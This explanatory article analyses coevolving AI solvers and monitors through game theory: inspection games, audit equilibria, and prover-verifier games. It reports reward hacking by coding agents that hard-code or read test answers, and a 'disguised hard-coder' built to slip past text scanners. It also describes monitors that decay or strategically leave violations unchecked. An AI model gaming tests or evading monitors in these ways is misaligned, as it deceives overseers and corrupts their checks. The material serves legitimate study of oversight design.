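# Coevolving solutions and alignment monitors: what equilibrium they reach and whether the monitors catch unseen violations

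## What does it mean to evolve solutions and monitors against each other?

Coevolving solutions and monitors means training two learners at once. One produces solutions, which can be programs, answers or policies for acting. The other produces monitors, which are rules that flag or pass each solution. A solution that breaks the designer's rules is a violation, whether or not any monitor flags it. A solution scores higher by getting past the current monitors, and a monitor scores higher by telling violations from acceptable work among the current solutions. The method comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that searches for good designs by copying, varying and selecting them. Since 2025, several groups have rebuilt the method with language models. The hope is that a monitor that keeps learning may close each loophole as solutions find it, whereas a fixed check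 leads to solutions that satisfy only that check.

### The training loop

One round runs as follows.

1. The solution side produces a batch of solutions to some task.
2. The monitors look at each solution and flag it or pass it.
3. A source outside the game settles which solutions really are violations. Its verdict on a solution is the ground-truth label.
4. Both sides receive scores. A solution usually gains points for doing the task and loses them when a monitor flags it. A monitor gains points when its verdict agrees with the label.
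5. Each side moves towards its better-scoring members. An evolutionary system keeps the best ones and breeds variants of them; a neural network adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
6. The next round begins with the new solutions and the new monitors.

Implementations differ a good deal in step 5. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, alternated between training one language model to write Python programs and training a second to audit them. They froze the auditor while training the programmer against it, then froze the programmer and trained the auditor on fresh programs from the updated programmer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, alternated in the same way, with simulated propaganda accounts as the solutions and a detector as the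 monitor. Their accounts sometimes faced a detector from an archive, a store of opponents from earlier rounds, instead of the latest detector.

### Hillis's sorting networks

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes the best-known early system of this kind, which did not involve language. Its goal was to find small sorting networks. A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Smaller networks use fewer comparators. For lists of 16 numbers, people had reduced the number of comparators from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

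Hillis first evolved the networks alone. The population held 65,536 candidates spread over a grid. In each generation the system scored every network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly, kept the better half, and bred neighbours. The best network from runs of up to 5,000 generations needed 65 comparators. Hillis traced this disappointing result to two causes. The population settled on a few decent designs that no small change could improve, and after the first few generations nearly every network sorted nearly every test list, so the scores hardly separated better networks from worse ones.

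Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of those lists that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. The best network now needed 61 comparators. The evolving tests helped because once a flawed design had spread, any test that exposed its flaw scored well and spread in turn, so the design could not stay common. They also saved computing time, since a few targeted tests per network replaced many easy ones.

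| 16-input sorting networks | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Evolved with ordinary tests | 65 |
| Evolved against evolving tests | 61 |
| Best by hand (Green, 1969) | 60 |

The comparison is loose. Hillis reported the best network from each set-up rather than an average over matched runs, and some runs with evolving tests lasted tens of thousands of generations. Those longer runs partly show the benefit of evolving tests, though, since runs with a fixed measure of success tended to get stuck within a few hundred generations. Hillis also seeded the population with the 32 opening comparators that most of the best known networks share. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* still lists Green's 60 comparators as the smallest known size, with a proven lower bound of 57.

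### Where the ground-truth labels enter

Hillis had the advantage that his tests could not be wrong. Each test was only a list of numbers, and it was trivial to check whether a network had put them in order. A weak test could let a bad network pass, but no test could make a good one fail. A monitor can both miss real violations and flag solutions that have none, so someone has to supply the ground truth to check it against.

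*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is halfway between Hillis's tests and a full monitor. One language model writes code, and another reads it and writes five tests meant to break it. Each test pairs an input with a predicted answer. Because the prediction may be wrong, Wang and colleagues first run every test on a reference solution. They discard tests that crash or repeat, and replace wrong predictions with the reference's answer. The code model gets more reward for passing the remaining tests. Half of the test model's reward is for writing valid tests, and half is for writing hard ones. An archive called the Mistake Book keeps the tests that earlier programs failed, so that old bugs do not return.

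*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one model to write both programs and unit tests, and labels a program correct only if it passes every test in a ground-truth set. According to the paper, rewarding a generated test whenever all the correct programs pass it encourages trivial tests that any program can pass.

Tian and Rizoiu label each account history by its source, either the simulated propagandist or a real, unconnected Twitter user, and hide the label from the detector. The detector earns +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for flagging a genuine user and −2 for letting a propagandist through. In the evasion-only version of the game, the propagandist earns +1 for a pass and −1 for a flag, and its reward doesn't depend on the label. The propagandist counts as a violation whatever it does, so this game can train a monitor but cannot produce an aligned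 solution. Agarwal and colleagues instead run each program on ground-truth tests and base rewards on both whether the program was correct and whether the auditor objected. The programmer can then do better by writing correct code or by declining to answer.

### A score that depends on the opponent

Ordinary evolutionary search uses a fixed fitness function, a rule that gives a solution $s$ the same score $f(s)$ whenever and wherever it turns up. In coevolution the score of $s$ in round $t$ is an average over the monitors that happen to exist in that round:

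$$F_t(s) = \frac{1}{|M_t|}\sum_{m \in M_t} U_S(s, m)$$

Here $M_t$ is the current set of monitors and $U_S(s,m)$ is what the solution earns against monitor $m$. Chong, Tiño and Yao, in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, call the first kind of fitness absolute and the second relative. They note that researchers usually blame relative fitness for the method's characteristic problems, such as populations that cycle or one side outclassing the other so badly that scores become uninformative. A more basic problem is that a rising score may mean either that the solutions have improved or that the monitors have got worse.

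A small example makes this concrete. Programs must pass a visible suite of ten tests. Honest programs solve the general problem and manage eight of the ten. Other programs hard-code, meaning that they store or look up the expected answers, and so pass all ten. There are two kinds of monitor. The text scanner searches a program's text for suspicious constants. The re-runner executes the program on ten fresh inputs of the same difficulty and flags it if it solves at least four fewer than it solved in the visible suite; the allowance spares honest programs that are merely unlucky. Five programs meet these monitors:

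- The *plain honest* program solves the problem with no unusual constants.
- The *honest program with a lookup table* needs a legitimate table of constants, such as the lengths of the months.
- The *open hard-coder* lists the ten visible answers in its text.
- The *disguised hard-coder* reads the answers from the test file while it runs, so its text looks clean.
- The *patched* program works like the plain honest one, but lists the answers to the two visible tests that it would otherwise fail. On fresh inputs it drops only from ten to eight.

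A program's score is the number of visible tests it passes, multiplied by the share of monitors that accept it. The last three columns show that score for three mixes of ten monitors.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Text scanner | Re-runner | 9 scanners, 1 re-runner | 5 and 5 | 1 scanner, 9 re-runners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest | 8 | passes | passes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Honest, lookup table | 8 | flags | passes | 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 |
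| Open hard-coder | 10 | flags | flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised hard-coder | 10 | passes | flags | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Patched | 10 | flags | passes | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The programs are the same in every column, but their ranking changes with the mix of monitors. The disguised hard-coder ranks first when scanners dominate, the patched program ranks first when re-runners dominate, and the plain honest program ranks first only when scanners make up between 20% and 80% of the monitors.

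Real coding agents produce programs much like these. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial agents from 2025 on hard programming problems, giving them a readable file of tests and holding other tests back. On the 145 problems with an unambiguous specification, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of cases and OpenAI's Codex in 0.7%. Claude Code also wrote "heuristic solutions" in 20.7% of cases, for instance programs that work through small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. The held-back tests, which resemble the re-runner, missed three of those heuristic programs and wrongly failed four legitimate attempts. GPT-5 did better when it judged the programs by reading their code, with one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and no known misses. The lack of known misses deserves some caution, because there were only 12 confirmed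 cases to find and people mostly reviewed programs that some detector had already flagged, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably have gone uncounted.

### Error rates and equilibria

Two numbers describe a monitor's mistakes. The miss rate is the share of violations that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable solutions that it flags:

$$\text{miss rate} = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{violation}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{acceptable})$$

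With one program of each type in the population, the text scanner misses one violation in three and raises a false alarm on one honest program in two. The re-runner also misses one violation in three but raises no false alarms. These rates depend on the population as well as the monitor. If disguised hard-coders grow to nine-tenths of the violations, the scanner's miss rate rises to at least 90%, even though the scanner is unchanged.

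The remaining terms come from game theory. Write $U_M(s,m)$ for what a monitor earns, and let $s$ and $m$ stand for mixes as well as for single programs and monitors. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given strategy of the other player:

$$\mathrm{BR}(m) = \arg\max_{s} U_S(s, m)$$

Against scanners alone, the best response is to disguise. Against a population of disguised hard-coders, the monitor's best response is to re-run.

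A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(s^*, m^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$U_S(s^*, m^*) \ge U_S(s, m^*) \ \text{ and } \ U_M(s^*, m^*) \ge U_M(s^*, m) \quad \text{for all } s, m$$

Suppose every program is honest and the monitors are split evenly between the two kinds. A program that switches to disguise or patching drops from 8 points to 5. A monitor that switches kind gains nothing, because both kinds correctly pass every program. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and a mixed one, since the monitors use two strategies. The toy game has no equilibrium with only one kind of monitor, because programs would switch to the trick that kind misses, and the other kind of monitor would then score higher. Even the honest equilibrium has a weakness, since the rewards don't keep the monitors near an even split once the violations are gone.

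A Stackelberg equilibrium describes the case in which one player commits first, knowing that the other will see the commitment and choose a best response. If the monitor leads, it picks

$$m^* \in \arg\max_{m} U_M(\mathrm{BR}(m), m)$$

An overseer who commits to using only the scanner gets disguised programs, and one who commits to using only the re-runner gets patched programs. An overseer who commits to choosing between them with a fair coin toss gets honest programs. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys how alignment research uses both equilibria and gives their general forms.

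### Two separate questions

Whether coevolution works is really two questions with different answers. One is whether the game ends with aligned solutions. A population that no monitor flags may consist of aligned programs or of programs with well-hidden violations, and only the ground-truth labels can distinguish them. Catching violations is also a worse result than having none. In a toy version of their game, Agarwal and colleagues value a correct, unflagged answer at 1, a caught error at 0.5 and a missed error at −1.

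The other question is whether the game produces a monitor that works on solutions from elsewhere. Success on the first question does not guarantee this and may even hinder it. In the all-honest equilibrium above, no violations remain from which to compute a miss rate, and a monitor that had decayed into passing everything would receive the same reward as one that could still catch violations. Conversely, Tian and Rizoiu's evasive propagandists never become acceptable, and the detector is the only useful result. A monitor's value depends on how well it does against a held-out population, meaning accounts or programs from a source that played no part in its training. A scanner that evolved against one lineage of disguised hard-coders may have learned only to recognize how that lineage opens the test file.

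## Can all solutions be aligned while the monitors stay effective?

Solutions usually cannot all be aligned while the monitors stay effective if both sides choose at the same time and monitoring itself reduces a monitor's payoff. When every solution is aligned, a monitor has nothing to catch and gets a higher payoff by not checking. Without checks, solutions gain by violating the rules again. The only equilibrium is then a mixture in which some solutions break the rules and some violations go undetected. A small model by Agarwal and colleagues shows how large each share is and which rewards can change it.

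### The solver-auditor game

The model has two players and considers one prompt at a time. The solver, which produces the solution, gives an aligned answer with probability $p$ and a violation otherwise. The monitor, or auditor, audits the answer with probability $q$. An audit sends the answer to an outside check, such as a test suite or a trusted judge, which for now always returns the ground-truth label. The payoffs are:

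- The solver receives $r_A$ if its answer is aligned or escapes an audit, and the lower amount $r_M$ if an audit exposes a violation. It also gains $\Omega$ from every violation, caught or not.
- The monitor pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit. It earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ if the audit exposes a violation and pays a further $r_{\text{fp}}$ if the answer was aligned. It gets nothing when it doesn't audit.

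The gain $\Omega$ stands for whatever else in training favours violations. Training on human feedback, for example, may reward a plausible wrong answer more than an admission of uncertainty. The expected payoffs are

$$U_S = r_A + (1-p)\,\big[\Omega - q\,(r_A - r_M)\big]$$

$$U_M = q\,\big[(1-p)\,r_{\text{catch}} - p\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}\big]$$

The penalty gap $r_A - r_M$ is what the solver loses when an audit exposes a violation. Suppose $r_{\text{catch}} = 1$, $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.1$, $r_{\text{fp}} = 0.5$, $\Omega = 0.5$ and the penalty gap is 2. If the solver never violates and the monitor never audits, the solver gains 0.5 by starting to violate. The monitor then gains 0.9 by starting to audit. Under constant audits, the solver gains 1.5 by returning to aligned answers, because it gives up 0.5 and avoids a loss of 2. The monitor then gains 0.6 by no longer auditing, which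 returns both players to where they started. Every pure combination gives one of them a reason to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

Pure equilibria exist in unusual cases. If violating brings no gain, the solver stays aligned without audits. If the gain is at least as large as the penalty gap, the solver violates even under constant audits. If an audit lowers the monitor's payoff by more than a catch raises it, the monitor never audits. Full alignment under constant auditing is an equilibrium only when $r_{\text{audit}} + r_{\text{fp}} \le 0$ and the penalty gap is at least $\Omega$. The first condition means that auditing good work must not lower the monitor's payoff. The all-honest equilibrium in the earlier example of text scanners and re-runners relied on auditing having no such effect. If re-running a program lowered the monitors' payoff slightly more than scanning it did,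 they would drift towards scanning and the disguised hard-coders would come back.

In the ordinary case the equilibrium is mixed. Setting both square brackets to zero gives

$$p^* = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad q^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

With the numbers above, the solver is aligned $0.9/1.5 = 60\%$ of the time and the monitor audits $0.5/2 = 25\%$ of answers. The table changes one reward at a time.

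| Change to the rewards | Aligned | Audited | Undetected violations, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| Penalty gap of 4 instead of 2 | 60% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Gain from violating of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 60% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Catch reward of 2 instead of 1 | 76% | 25% | 18% |
| No charge for auditing aligned work ($r_{\text{fp}} = 0$) | 90% | 25% | 7.5% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the auditing but leaves alignment at 60%, so more violations escape. Only the monitor's rewards change how often the solver complies. No longer reducing the monitor's reward when it audits aligned work looks like the best option here, but it would be risky with a monitor that reads the answers before flagging them, because that monitor would have little incentive to avoid false alarms.

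The monitor in this model audits answers without reading them, so it audits aligned answers and violations equally often. If an audit counts as a flag, it misses 75% of violations and flags 25% of aligned answers, which is no better than chance. Suppose instead that the monitor can read an answer, which reduces its payoff by 0.1, and that it flags 90% of the violations it reads and 5% of the aligned answers. If the payoffs for its flags stay the same, alignment rises to about 86%. But three in four violations still escape, because the solver mixes aligned answers and violations only when the chance of a violation being caught equals $\Omega/(r_A - r_M)$. A more accurate monitor therefore makes violations rarer but doesn't catch a larger share of them.

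### Why harsher penalties don't reduce violations

A player mixes two options only when both give the same expected reward. The solver's rewards therefore fix the audit rate, because that rate determines whether aligned answers and violations earn the solver the same. Likewise, the monitor's rewards fix the share of violations, because that share determines whether auditing is worthwhile.

Suppose the designer doubles the penalty gap while the monitor is still auditing 25% of answers. The average penalty for a violation is now 1, while the gain is 0.5, so violations fall. Most audits then find aligned work, so the monitor audits less. Once the audit rate drops below 12.5%, the gain from a violation again exceeds the average penalty, and violations return. The designer ends up with fewer audits, but the solver behaves as it did before.

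This contradicts the usual reading of the economics of crime. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that the public can choose both the chance of catching offenders and the size of the punishment. A rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against both. In that calculation, doubling the penalty gap leaves the audit rate at 25% and deters every violation.

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent as part of nature. Someone without an umbrella can use the chance of rain to decide whether to go out, because that chance doesn't change when people stay at home. But a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who patrol less when drivers slow down. Tsebelis proved that in such a game, raising the fine reduces enforcement but doesn't change how often drivers speed, and that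 rewarding lawful drivers has the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues' equilibrium is the same result in different notation, and they don't present the formula as new.

Both models are inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces this family to arms-control research in the 1960s. In a classic version by Melvin Dresher, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which a treaty partner could cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution. With two periods, one inspection and a penalty as large as the reward for cheating, the inspector inspects in the first period one time in three, and the partner cheats in that period equally often. If the inspector always chose the same period, the partner could safely cheat in the other.

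Evidence from human behavior supports part of the theory. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by Nagin for the National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since a real deterrent effect can also be hard to detect. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to penalties more than it predicts.

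### What a monitor learns when there are no violations

Suppose that some other arrangement does make every solution aligned. Even with unlimited auditing, the monitor's training data then contains no violations. Let $D(x)$ be the monitor's estimate of the probability that solution $x$ is a violation. Training on ground-truth labels pushes $D(x)$ towards the true probability for the solutions that occur in training. Since these are all aligned, the best estimate is 0 for each of them, and nothing constrains $D$ on solutions that never occur. A monitor that passes everything can therefore score as well as a capable one, as in the earlier all-honest example.

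The monitor's starting point and how its weights drift determine which of these monitors training produces. Any penalty for flagging favours the monitor that passes everything, and in one of Agarwal and colleagues' coding runs the auditor almost stopped objecting as the solver improved. The training signal also fades well before the last violation disappears. If one solution in 1,000 is a violation and each round contains 1,000 solutions, about 37% of rounds contain no violations.

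An archive of earlier violations keeps them in the training data but can't supply new kinds. The designer can also plant violations. Agarwal and colleagues cite an economic model by David Rahman in which occasional deliberate violations keep a costly monitor honest. Planted violations give the monitor training examples and an incentive to keep checking, but only for the kinds of violation the designer thought of or managed to induce.

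The situation resembles the end state of a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability $G(x)$ that an item $x$ is real. Suppose $x$ turns up with frequency $a(x)$ in the real data and $b(x)$ in the generated data, and training shows the discriminator equal amounts of both. Its score for that item is

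$$a(x)\log G(x) + b(x)\log\big(1 - G(x)\big)$$

which is highest at

$$G^*(x) = \frac{a(x)}{a(x)+b(x)}$$

The best discriminator outputs 3/4 for an image that is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data. When the generator matches the real data exactly, $a(x) = b(x)$ for every item, so the best discriminator always outputs 1/2 and does no better than chance.

A monitor trained on ground-truth labels reaches a different equilibrium from a GAN's discriminator. A GAN's labels record only where an item came from, so once the two sources match, the discriminator can't infer the label from the item's content, and its best output is 1/2. A monitor's labels depend on what the solution does, so when every solution complies, every label is "acceptable" and the best monitor correctly outputs 0 each time. It gets no practice with violations at that point, but unlike a GAN's discriminator,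 it hasn't lost the ability to tell the two classes apart. If violations return and leave any trace that the monitor can see, it can learn to recognize them from labelled examples.

The GAN analogy does hold when a violation leaves no visible trace. Two programs that look identical may behave differently because of a file the monitor can't read. The monitor can then do no better than output the share of violations among programs that look the same. Tian and Rizoiu's propaganda detector is also closer to a GAN, because its labels record only an account's source. If a propagandist copied real users perfectly, the detector could do no better than guess.

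### What changes when the assumptions fail

The result of 60% alignment and 25% auditing assumes that both players adapt rationally, that the gain from violating is known, that each prompt is a separate game, and that the solver controls whether its answer is aligned.

Neural networks adapt through training and don't calculate equilibria. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that training makes some behaviour more likely. Tsebelis argued that this kind of adaptation is enough, since players who switch to whichever action currently has the higher payoff have the same equilibrium. Such players may never reach it, though. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy peers with higher payoffs. In very large populations, the shares of citizens who commit violations and inspectors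 who inspect cycle around the mixed equilibrium forever, and the average violation rate still doesn't depend on the penalty.

Small populations behave differently, because chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, Ishikawa and Fontanari found that very heavy penalties almost always ended with no offenders. Heavy penalties bring the share of offenders close to zero in each cycle, where a small random fluctuation can eliminate them. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked well, and moderate ones worked worst. Where inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference and a low initial crime rate was harmful, because the inspectors stopped inspecting first and then everyone offended.

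These simulations partly restore the case for heavy penalties, but their results depend on a strategy never returning once nobody uses it. Mutation in an evolutionary system and random sampling in a language model can both bring violations back.

The gain from violating is also hard to measure, and in Agarwal and colleagues' model it can change during training. If it rises from 0.5 to 1, the equilibrium audit rate doubles to 50%. If it exceeds the penalty gap of 2, no amount of auditing deters the solver. Uncertainty about the gain doesn't by itself make larger penalties reduce violations. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population of solvers, the monitor is still indifferent between auditing and not auditing only when 40% of answers are violations. The audit rate therefore settles where it deters the 60% of solvers with the smallest gains. That rate is 30% with a penalty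 gap of 2 and 15% with a gap of 4.

In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) reports that harsher penalties still leave crime unchanged in a model where both sides have incomplete information. The result weakens if auditing costs some monitors much more than others. As violations become rarer, monitors with high costs stop auditing while those with low costs continue, so a harsher penalty reduces both auditing and violations.

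Real training covers many prompts. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, the solver gains 0.2 by violating on an easy prompt and 0.8 on a hard one, and the monitor can't tell which is which. With the original rewards, the equilibrium audit rate is 40%. The solver is always aligned on the easy prompts but violates on 80% of the hard ones, so someone looking only at the overall alignment rate of 60% would miss a serious failure on hard prompts. Agarwal and colleagues add that one set of network weights has to serve every prompt, so training may be unable to reach the equilibrium for each of them.

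Solutions can also break the rules in more than one way. Tsebelis extended the argument to offenders with a choice of crimes. Changing a penalty either leaves their mix of crimes unchanged and alters what the police look for, or leads them to commit a different set of crimes. By the same reasoning, a heavier penalty for hard-coding might leave it as common as before while the monitors switched to checking for other violations, or it might lead programs to cheat in another way.

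Honest mistakes by the solver can help keep the monitor working. Agarwal and colleagues extend their model so that answers sometimes turn out differently from what the solver intended. If 10% of its attempts at aligned answers fail, the monitor has wrong answers to catch even when the solver always tries to comply. With the audit costs used above and a check that makes no errors, a catch reward of more than 5.5 then makes constant auditing worthwhile. Full effort by the solver and constant auditing are then an equilibrium, but one in ten answers is still wrong and the designer has to pay for checking all of them.

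### Random review and changing rewards

Agarwal and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. One is to send every flagged answer to a judge, along with a random sample of unflagged answers. If the judge is always right and reviews 5% of unflagged answers, every violation has at least a 5% chance of being caught. A penalty gap of more than 10 then deters violations with a gain of 0.5, however few violations the monitor flags. This works because the designer commits to the review rate in advance, so it doesn't fall when violations become rare. Random review can also reveal violations the monitor missed, so the designer can penalize the monitor for them. Once violations stop, however, there are no misses to penalize, and the monitor may still get worse at detecting violations.

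The other proposal is to change the rewards during training. The designer's preferred outcome is an aligned solver and a monitor that doesn't need to audit, but no fixed rewards make this an equilibrium as long as the solver gains from violations. Since models learn gradually, a controller may be able to change the rewards before behaviour moves far from that outcome. Suppose the solver is 95% aligned. With the original rewards, the monitor loses 0.525 on an average audit, so it learns to audit less. If the controller raises the reward for a catch to 3 and removes the penalty for auditing aligned work, the monitor gains 0.05 per audit on average, and auditing recovers. Keeping the new rewards permanently would move the equilibrium to about 97% alignment, but training may not settle there.

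In practice, their controller works by trial and error. It picks one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models train under it, and measures how well the results serve the designer on held-out problems. It tends to return to sets that have done well recently while still trying the others. In the coding experiments, this produced better results on held-out problems than either of two fixed reward schemes. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that the process must converge. The controller can also learn only from violations that occur. If there are hardly any, its measurements can't show whether the monitor has stopped working or has nothing to find.

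## Does it matter whether the monitor or the solution moves first?

The order matters, but whether letting the monitor move first helps depends on how the monitor is rewarded. In the solver-auditor game, the solver does better by complying once the monitor audits more than 25% of answers, but simultaneous play can't sustain a rate that high. A designer who commits in advance to auditing 26% of answers therefore makes compliance the solver's best response. But a monitor rewarded for each catch does better by committing to just under 25%, so that violations continue and it can catch some of them.

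### Committing to an audit rate

At an audit rate of 26%, a violation gains the solver 0.5 but brings an average penalty of 0.26 × 2 = 0.52, so the solver always complies. The monitor then loses 0.6 on every audit because the work is always aligned, an average loss of 0.156 per answer. At 24%, the average penalty is only 0.48, so the solver always violates. The monitor then gains 0.9 per audit, or 0.216 per answer, and the gain per answer rises toward 0.225 as the audit rate approaches 25% from below.

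| Who commits first | Aligned | Audited | Undetected violations, as a share of all answers | Monitor's payoff per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (simultaneous play) | 60% | 25% | 30% | 0 |
| Solver | just over 60% | 0% | just under 40% | 0 |
| Monitor, in its own interest | 0% | just under 25% | just over 75% | about 0.225 |
| Designer, on the monitor's behalf | 100% | 26% | 0% | −0.156 |

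If the solver moves first, it complies just often enough to make audits not worthwhile, so all its violations go undetected. The self-interested monitor still produces the worst result in the table.

Von Stengel gives the general condition for commitment to bring compliance: at the audit rate where the solver is indifferent, the inspector must prefer compliance to violation. Arms-control inspectors usually meet it, because even a caught violation means that the inspection regime has failed. The monitor here doesn't, since at 25% it would lose 0.15 per answer if the solver complied and gain 0.225 if the solver violated. Charging the monitor for violations it misses can reverse that preference. With a charge of $c$ per miss, the monitor prefers to deter violations when

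$$-0.15 > 0.225 - 0.75\,c, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 0.5$$

When the charge is 1, a monitor that moves first deters every violation. If the designer then raises the reward for a catch from 1 to 3, the monitor goes back to auditing just under 25% of answers, and the solver violates every time. Under simultaneous play, the same raise would cut violations from 24% to 13%. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, also found that stronger incentives to enforce the law led to more offences in an inspection game where the inspector moves first.

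An inspector may not need to announce a commitment. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modelled one forward-looking inspector facing many short-sighted offenders who adapt over time. That inspector earned as much as one who could commit. By the same logic, a monitor trained to maximise its catches over a whole training run might learn to leave some violations undeterred.

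Moving first also has limits for an inspector who wants compliance. In von Stengel's game of limited inspections, a leading inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities as in simultaneous play. The other side then complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. In the earlier example with two periods and one inspection, if the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from an undetected one, commitment halves the inspector's expected loss, from 2/3 to 1/3 of the loss from an undetected violation. The remaining third comes from cases where the inspector uses the inspection in the first period. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares how strongly each side responds to the other and shows that an enforcer sometimes does better by letting the offender move first and fitting enforcement to the offences.

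The 26% rule is also fragile. It leaves the solver only 0.02 worse off per violation, a difference that could easily be lost in training noise. If the gain from violating is 0.53 instead of 0.5, the solver violates every time. Auditing 40% of answers would deter any violation that gains the solver less than 0.8. The designer also has to enforce the rate, for instance through random review, because the monitor would earn more by auditing less.

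### Prover-verifier games

The conflict over catches disappears if the monitor is rewarded equally for correctly passing good work and correctly flagging bad work. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies such a game. A powerful but untrusted model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker, trusted model, the verifier, that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The verifier is the monitor, and the prover's message is the solution, which is a violation if it argues for "yes" when the true answer is no.

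One of their tasks is to decide whether a small image contains a blue plus sign. The monitor can examine only part of the image, so the prover sends it a location to check. If there is a blue plus, the monitor can find it there and answer yes. Otherwise the prover points to the most convincing patch it can find, and a good monitor answers no.

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the true answer, $z$ the prover's message and $v(\cdot \mid x, z)$ the probabilities that the monitor assigns to the two answers. Both players try to minimise a loss:

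$$L_{\text{monitor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log v(y \mid x, z)\big], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\big]$$

If the monitor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the prover's loss is 0.11 whether the correct answer is yes or no. The monitor's loss is also 0.11 if the correct answer is yes, but 2.3 if it is no. The prover and the monitor are therefore rewarded for the same verdict when the correct answer is yes and for opposite verdicts when it is no.

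A good monitor has two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. The value $v(x,z)$ is 1 when the monitor outputs yes, and $f(x)$ is 1 when yes is correct.

- *Completeness* means that some prover $p$ can lead the monitor to the right answer on every question: $v(x, p(x)) = f(x)$ for all $x$.
- *Soundness* means that no prover can get a wrong "yes": for every $p$ and $x$, if $v(x, p(x)) = 1$ then $f(x) = 1$.

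A monitor is sound if its miss rate is zero against every prover, and complete if its false-alarm rate is zero against at least one prover. A complete monitor can still raise false alarms when a prover argues badly.

Anil and colleagues varied who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question. A strategy is a full set of network weights, which determines how a player would act on any question. The table shows their results for all eight orderings. An equilibrium is necessary if every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and sufficient if every equilibrium is complete and sound.

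| Order of events | Equilibrium necessary? | Equilibrium sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover and monitor together, then question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Question, then prover and monitor together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Monitor, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Monitor, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Question, monitor, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
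| Prover, monitor, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, monitor | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, monitor | No | No | Trivial verifier |

When the monitor knows the question before it chooses its strategy, it can become the trivial verifier, which ignores the prover and always gives the answer that happens to be right. Its loss is zero, but it has learned nothing about checking. This shows why an equilibrium isn't sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. The argument is less convincing as a case that an equilibrium isn't necessary, because a complete and sound protocol also gives the monitor zero loss on a known question and seems to remain an equilibrium when both players choose at the same time.

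Flood-the-zone occurs when the prover commits first. Suppose half the questions have the answer yes. If the prover sends real proofs wherever they exist, the monitor learns to reject everything else, and the prover's loss on the other half is infinite. If the prover sends the same empty message every time, the monitor can only answer "50% yes", and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore minimizes its loss by sending uninformative messages. This result depends on the logarithm in the loss, which penalizes a firm rejection much more than it rewards a firm acceptance. If the prover's reward were the probability of "yes", it would average 0.5 under both strategies.

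The coordination problem can arise when the monitor and the prover choose at the same time. If the monitor ignores all messages and the prover sends empty ones, the prover gains nothing by writing real proofs and the monitor gains nothing by reading the messages. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although both would do better on the yes questions if they changed together.

### Why the monitor has to lead

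A complete and sound protocol must be a monitor-led equilibrium. The monitor is always right, so it can't reduce its loss. The prover already convinces the monitor whenever the answer is yes, and soundness prevents it from doing so when the answer is no. Neither player has a reason to change, whether they choose simultaneously or the monitor goes first.

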